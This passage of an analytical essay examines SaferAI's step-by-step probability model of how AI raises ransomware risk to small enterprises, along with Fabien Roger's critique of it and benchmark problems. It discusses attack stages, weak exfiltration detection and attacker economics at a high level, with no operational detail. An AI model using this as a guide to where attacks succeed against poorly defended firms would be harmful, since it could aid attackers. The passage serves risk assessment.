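To limit the number of questions, SaferAI did not ask for new estimates of any step with a baseline probability of at least 0.85. In the small-enterprise ransomware model, this rule covers four steps with probabilities below 1: mapping the network (0.85), collecting files (0.90), communicating with the malware (0.90) and sending the stolen data out (0.85). Their log gains are zero because of the rule, so they don't show that AI makes no difference to these steps.

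The four probabilities multiply to 0.585. If AI made all four steps certain, successful attacks would rise by 71%, more than the 63% from the five steps in the table above. Nobody expects AI to do that much, but even half that increase would be a substantial omission. Two other steps, scouting for targets and preparing tools, have a probability of 1 throughout. SaferAI expects AI to help with them but counts this help under later steps, so some of the credit for initial access may belong to better scouting.

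Sending the data out is a real example of a step that is likely to succeed partly because few people try to stop it. According to SaferAI's notes, small companies rarely have software to detect sensitive data leaving the network. If such software halved the step's 0.85 probability, the modelled probability of a successful attack would also halve, yet the step is credited with none of the uplift and only 6% of the baseline surprisal.

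Halving that probability might not halve real losses, because the model counts an attack as successful only if it completes every step. An attacker who steals files but fails to encrypt them can still demand money, and SaferAI notes that the ransomware group Cl0p increasingly skips encryption. At the baseline values, a fifth of the attackers who steal the data then fail at the impact step. Counting them as successful would raise the number of successes by a quarter, and the impact step would receive no credit.

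Dividing an attack into steps can also hide a shared driver. According to Anthropic, *scaffolding* will set the most dangerous attackers apart. Scaffolding is the software around an AI model that lets it carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. It could raise the number of attempts and several conditional probabilities together. SaferAI's attribution would divide its effect among those factors and would not list scaffolding separately.

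### Roger's objections

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, replying to the LessWrong post, doubted that multiplying narrow estimates is better than asking experts directly how much damage to expect. He supported having experts explain their predictions, since that makes them easier to audit. But he thought the model left out effects large enough to change the answer. The number of attacks might jump if attacking became very profitable, and companies losing too much money would improve their defences.

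SaferAI's own figures support the concern about profit. At baseline, each ransomware group takes in about $2.1 million a year from small enterprises. After costs, each of its ten members earns about $150,000, which SaferAI compares with a salary of about $30,000 for a Russian cybersecurity professional. If AI made attacks succeed more often, the difference would grow. In the expert workshop, some participants thought other barriers would limit the number of attackers and attacks. The ransomware organisation LockBit had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and some groups might avoid extra attacks for fear of attracting attention.

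Such responses would change the attribution as well as the total. Suppose AI raises the success probability by half, and the extra profit raises the number of attempts by half. The risk is 2.25 times as high, and each factor gets half the credit. A manager who reversed the rise in success would expect the risk to fall by a third, but if the attackers drawn in by profit also left, it would fall by 56%. Defenders' responses can also hide AI's effect. If AI would have raised the success probability by 80% but better backups cut it by a third, the observed rise is only 20%, and its log gain is 0.18 instead of 0.59.

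SaferAI agreed that its models were static and said this was probably their biggest drawback. It also said the models treat all parameters as independent. Copulas could represent some of the missing dependence, but experts would have to estimate additional parameters, and SaferAI wasn't sure the benefit would outweigh the errors in those estimates.

SaferAI defended the narrow questions by saying that experts had found them easier to reason about and easier to agree on, and that a textbook on eliciting probabilities cites older studies in their favour. Roger thought ease of agreement was a bad reason. If experts agree on the narrow facts but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the facts, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts asked for a total might each imagine a different attack, so their answers would differ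 even if their beliefs didn't.

SaferAI's main argument for explicit structure was that it shows where the risk comes from, which can inform decisions about mitigations and tests. A single estimate of the total can't show this, but the shares depend on a decomposition that the experts didn't choose. SaferAI hopes to ask for both kinds of estimate in future and use the direct ones to calibrate the detailed ones. If the two totals disagree, it should publish the difference next to the shares, since none of the factors explains that part of the risk.

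SaferAI has not yet compared the models with real incidents, and the post warns that the estimates "should not be used directly for decision-making without further validation". The paper suggests that the estimates may still be useful for relative and directional analysis, such as setting priorities. That is hard to accept for the attributions, because the problems with benchmarks, ranges and normalisation can each change a ranking or a sign.

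### Updating the models for newer AI

Late-2025 AI is no longer the state of the art. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, and Roger mentioned it as a model whose potential impact is hard to judge from its benchmark scores. The setting with both benchmarks solved was hypothetical in 2025 but is probably now the better guide. In that setting, the human experts' estimates spread the uplift more evenly over the steps and give lateral movement a larger share. Relative to the other steps, initial access becomes less of a bottleneck, while privilege escalation and lateral movement become harder.

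Entering new benchmark scores is also complicated. The study uses BountyBench's hardest mode, in which an agent has to find a flaw by itself and the best score was 12.5%. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) reports much higher scores for the same generation of agents in other modes, from 32.5% to 67.5% for exploiting a given flaw and up to 90% for repairing one. An attacker who can learn of a flaw from someone else may need only the ability to exploit it, so the choice of mode affects how much uplift the model predicts. SaferAI's procedure also requires data on which individual tasks an agent has solved, which are sparse. The database entry for Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* has results for only 28% of the combinations of its ten agents and 24 tasks.

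SaferAI says it is working to add other evidence, including tests on simulated company networks, transcripts of AI systems at work and records of incidents. It also plans to release all nine models in full and is applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is taking a more qualitative approach to the risk of losing control of AI systems.
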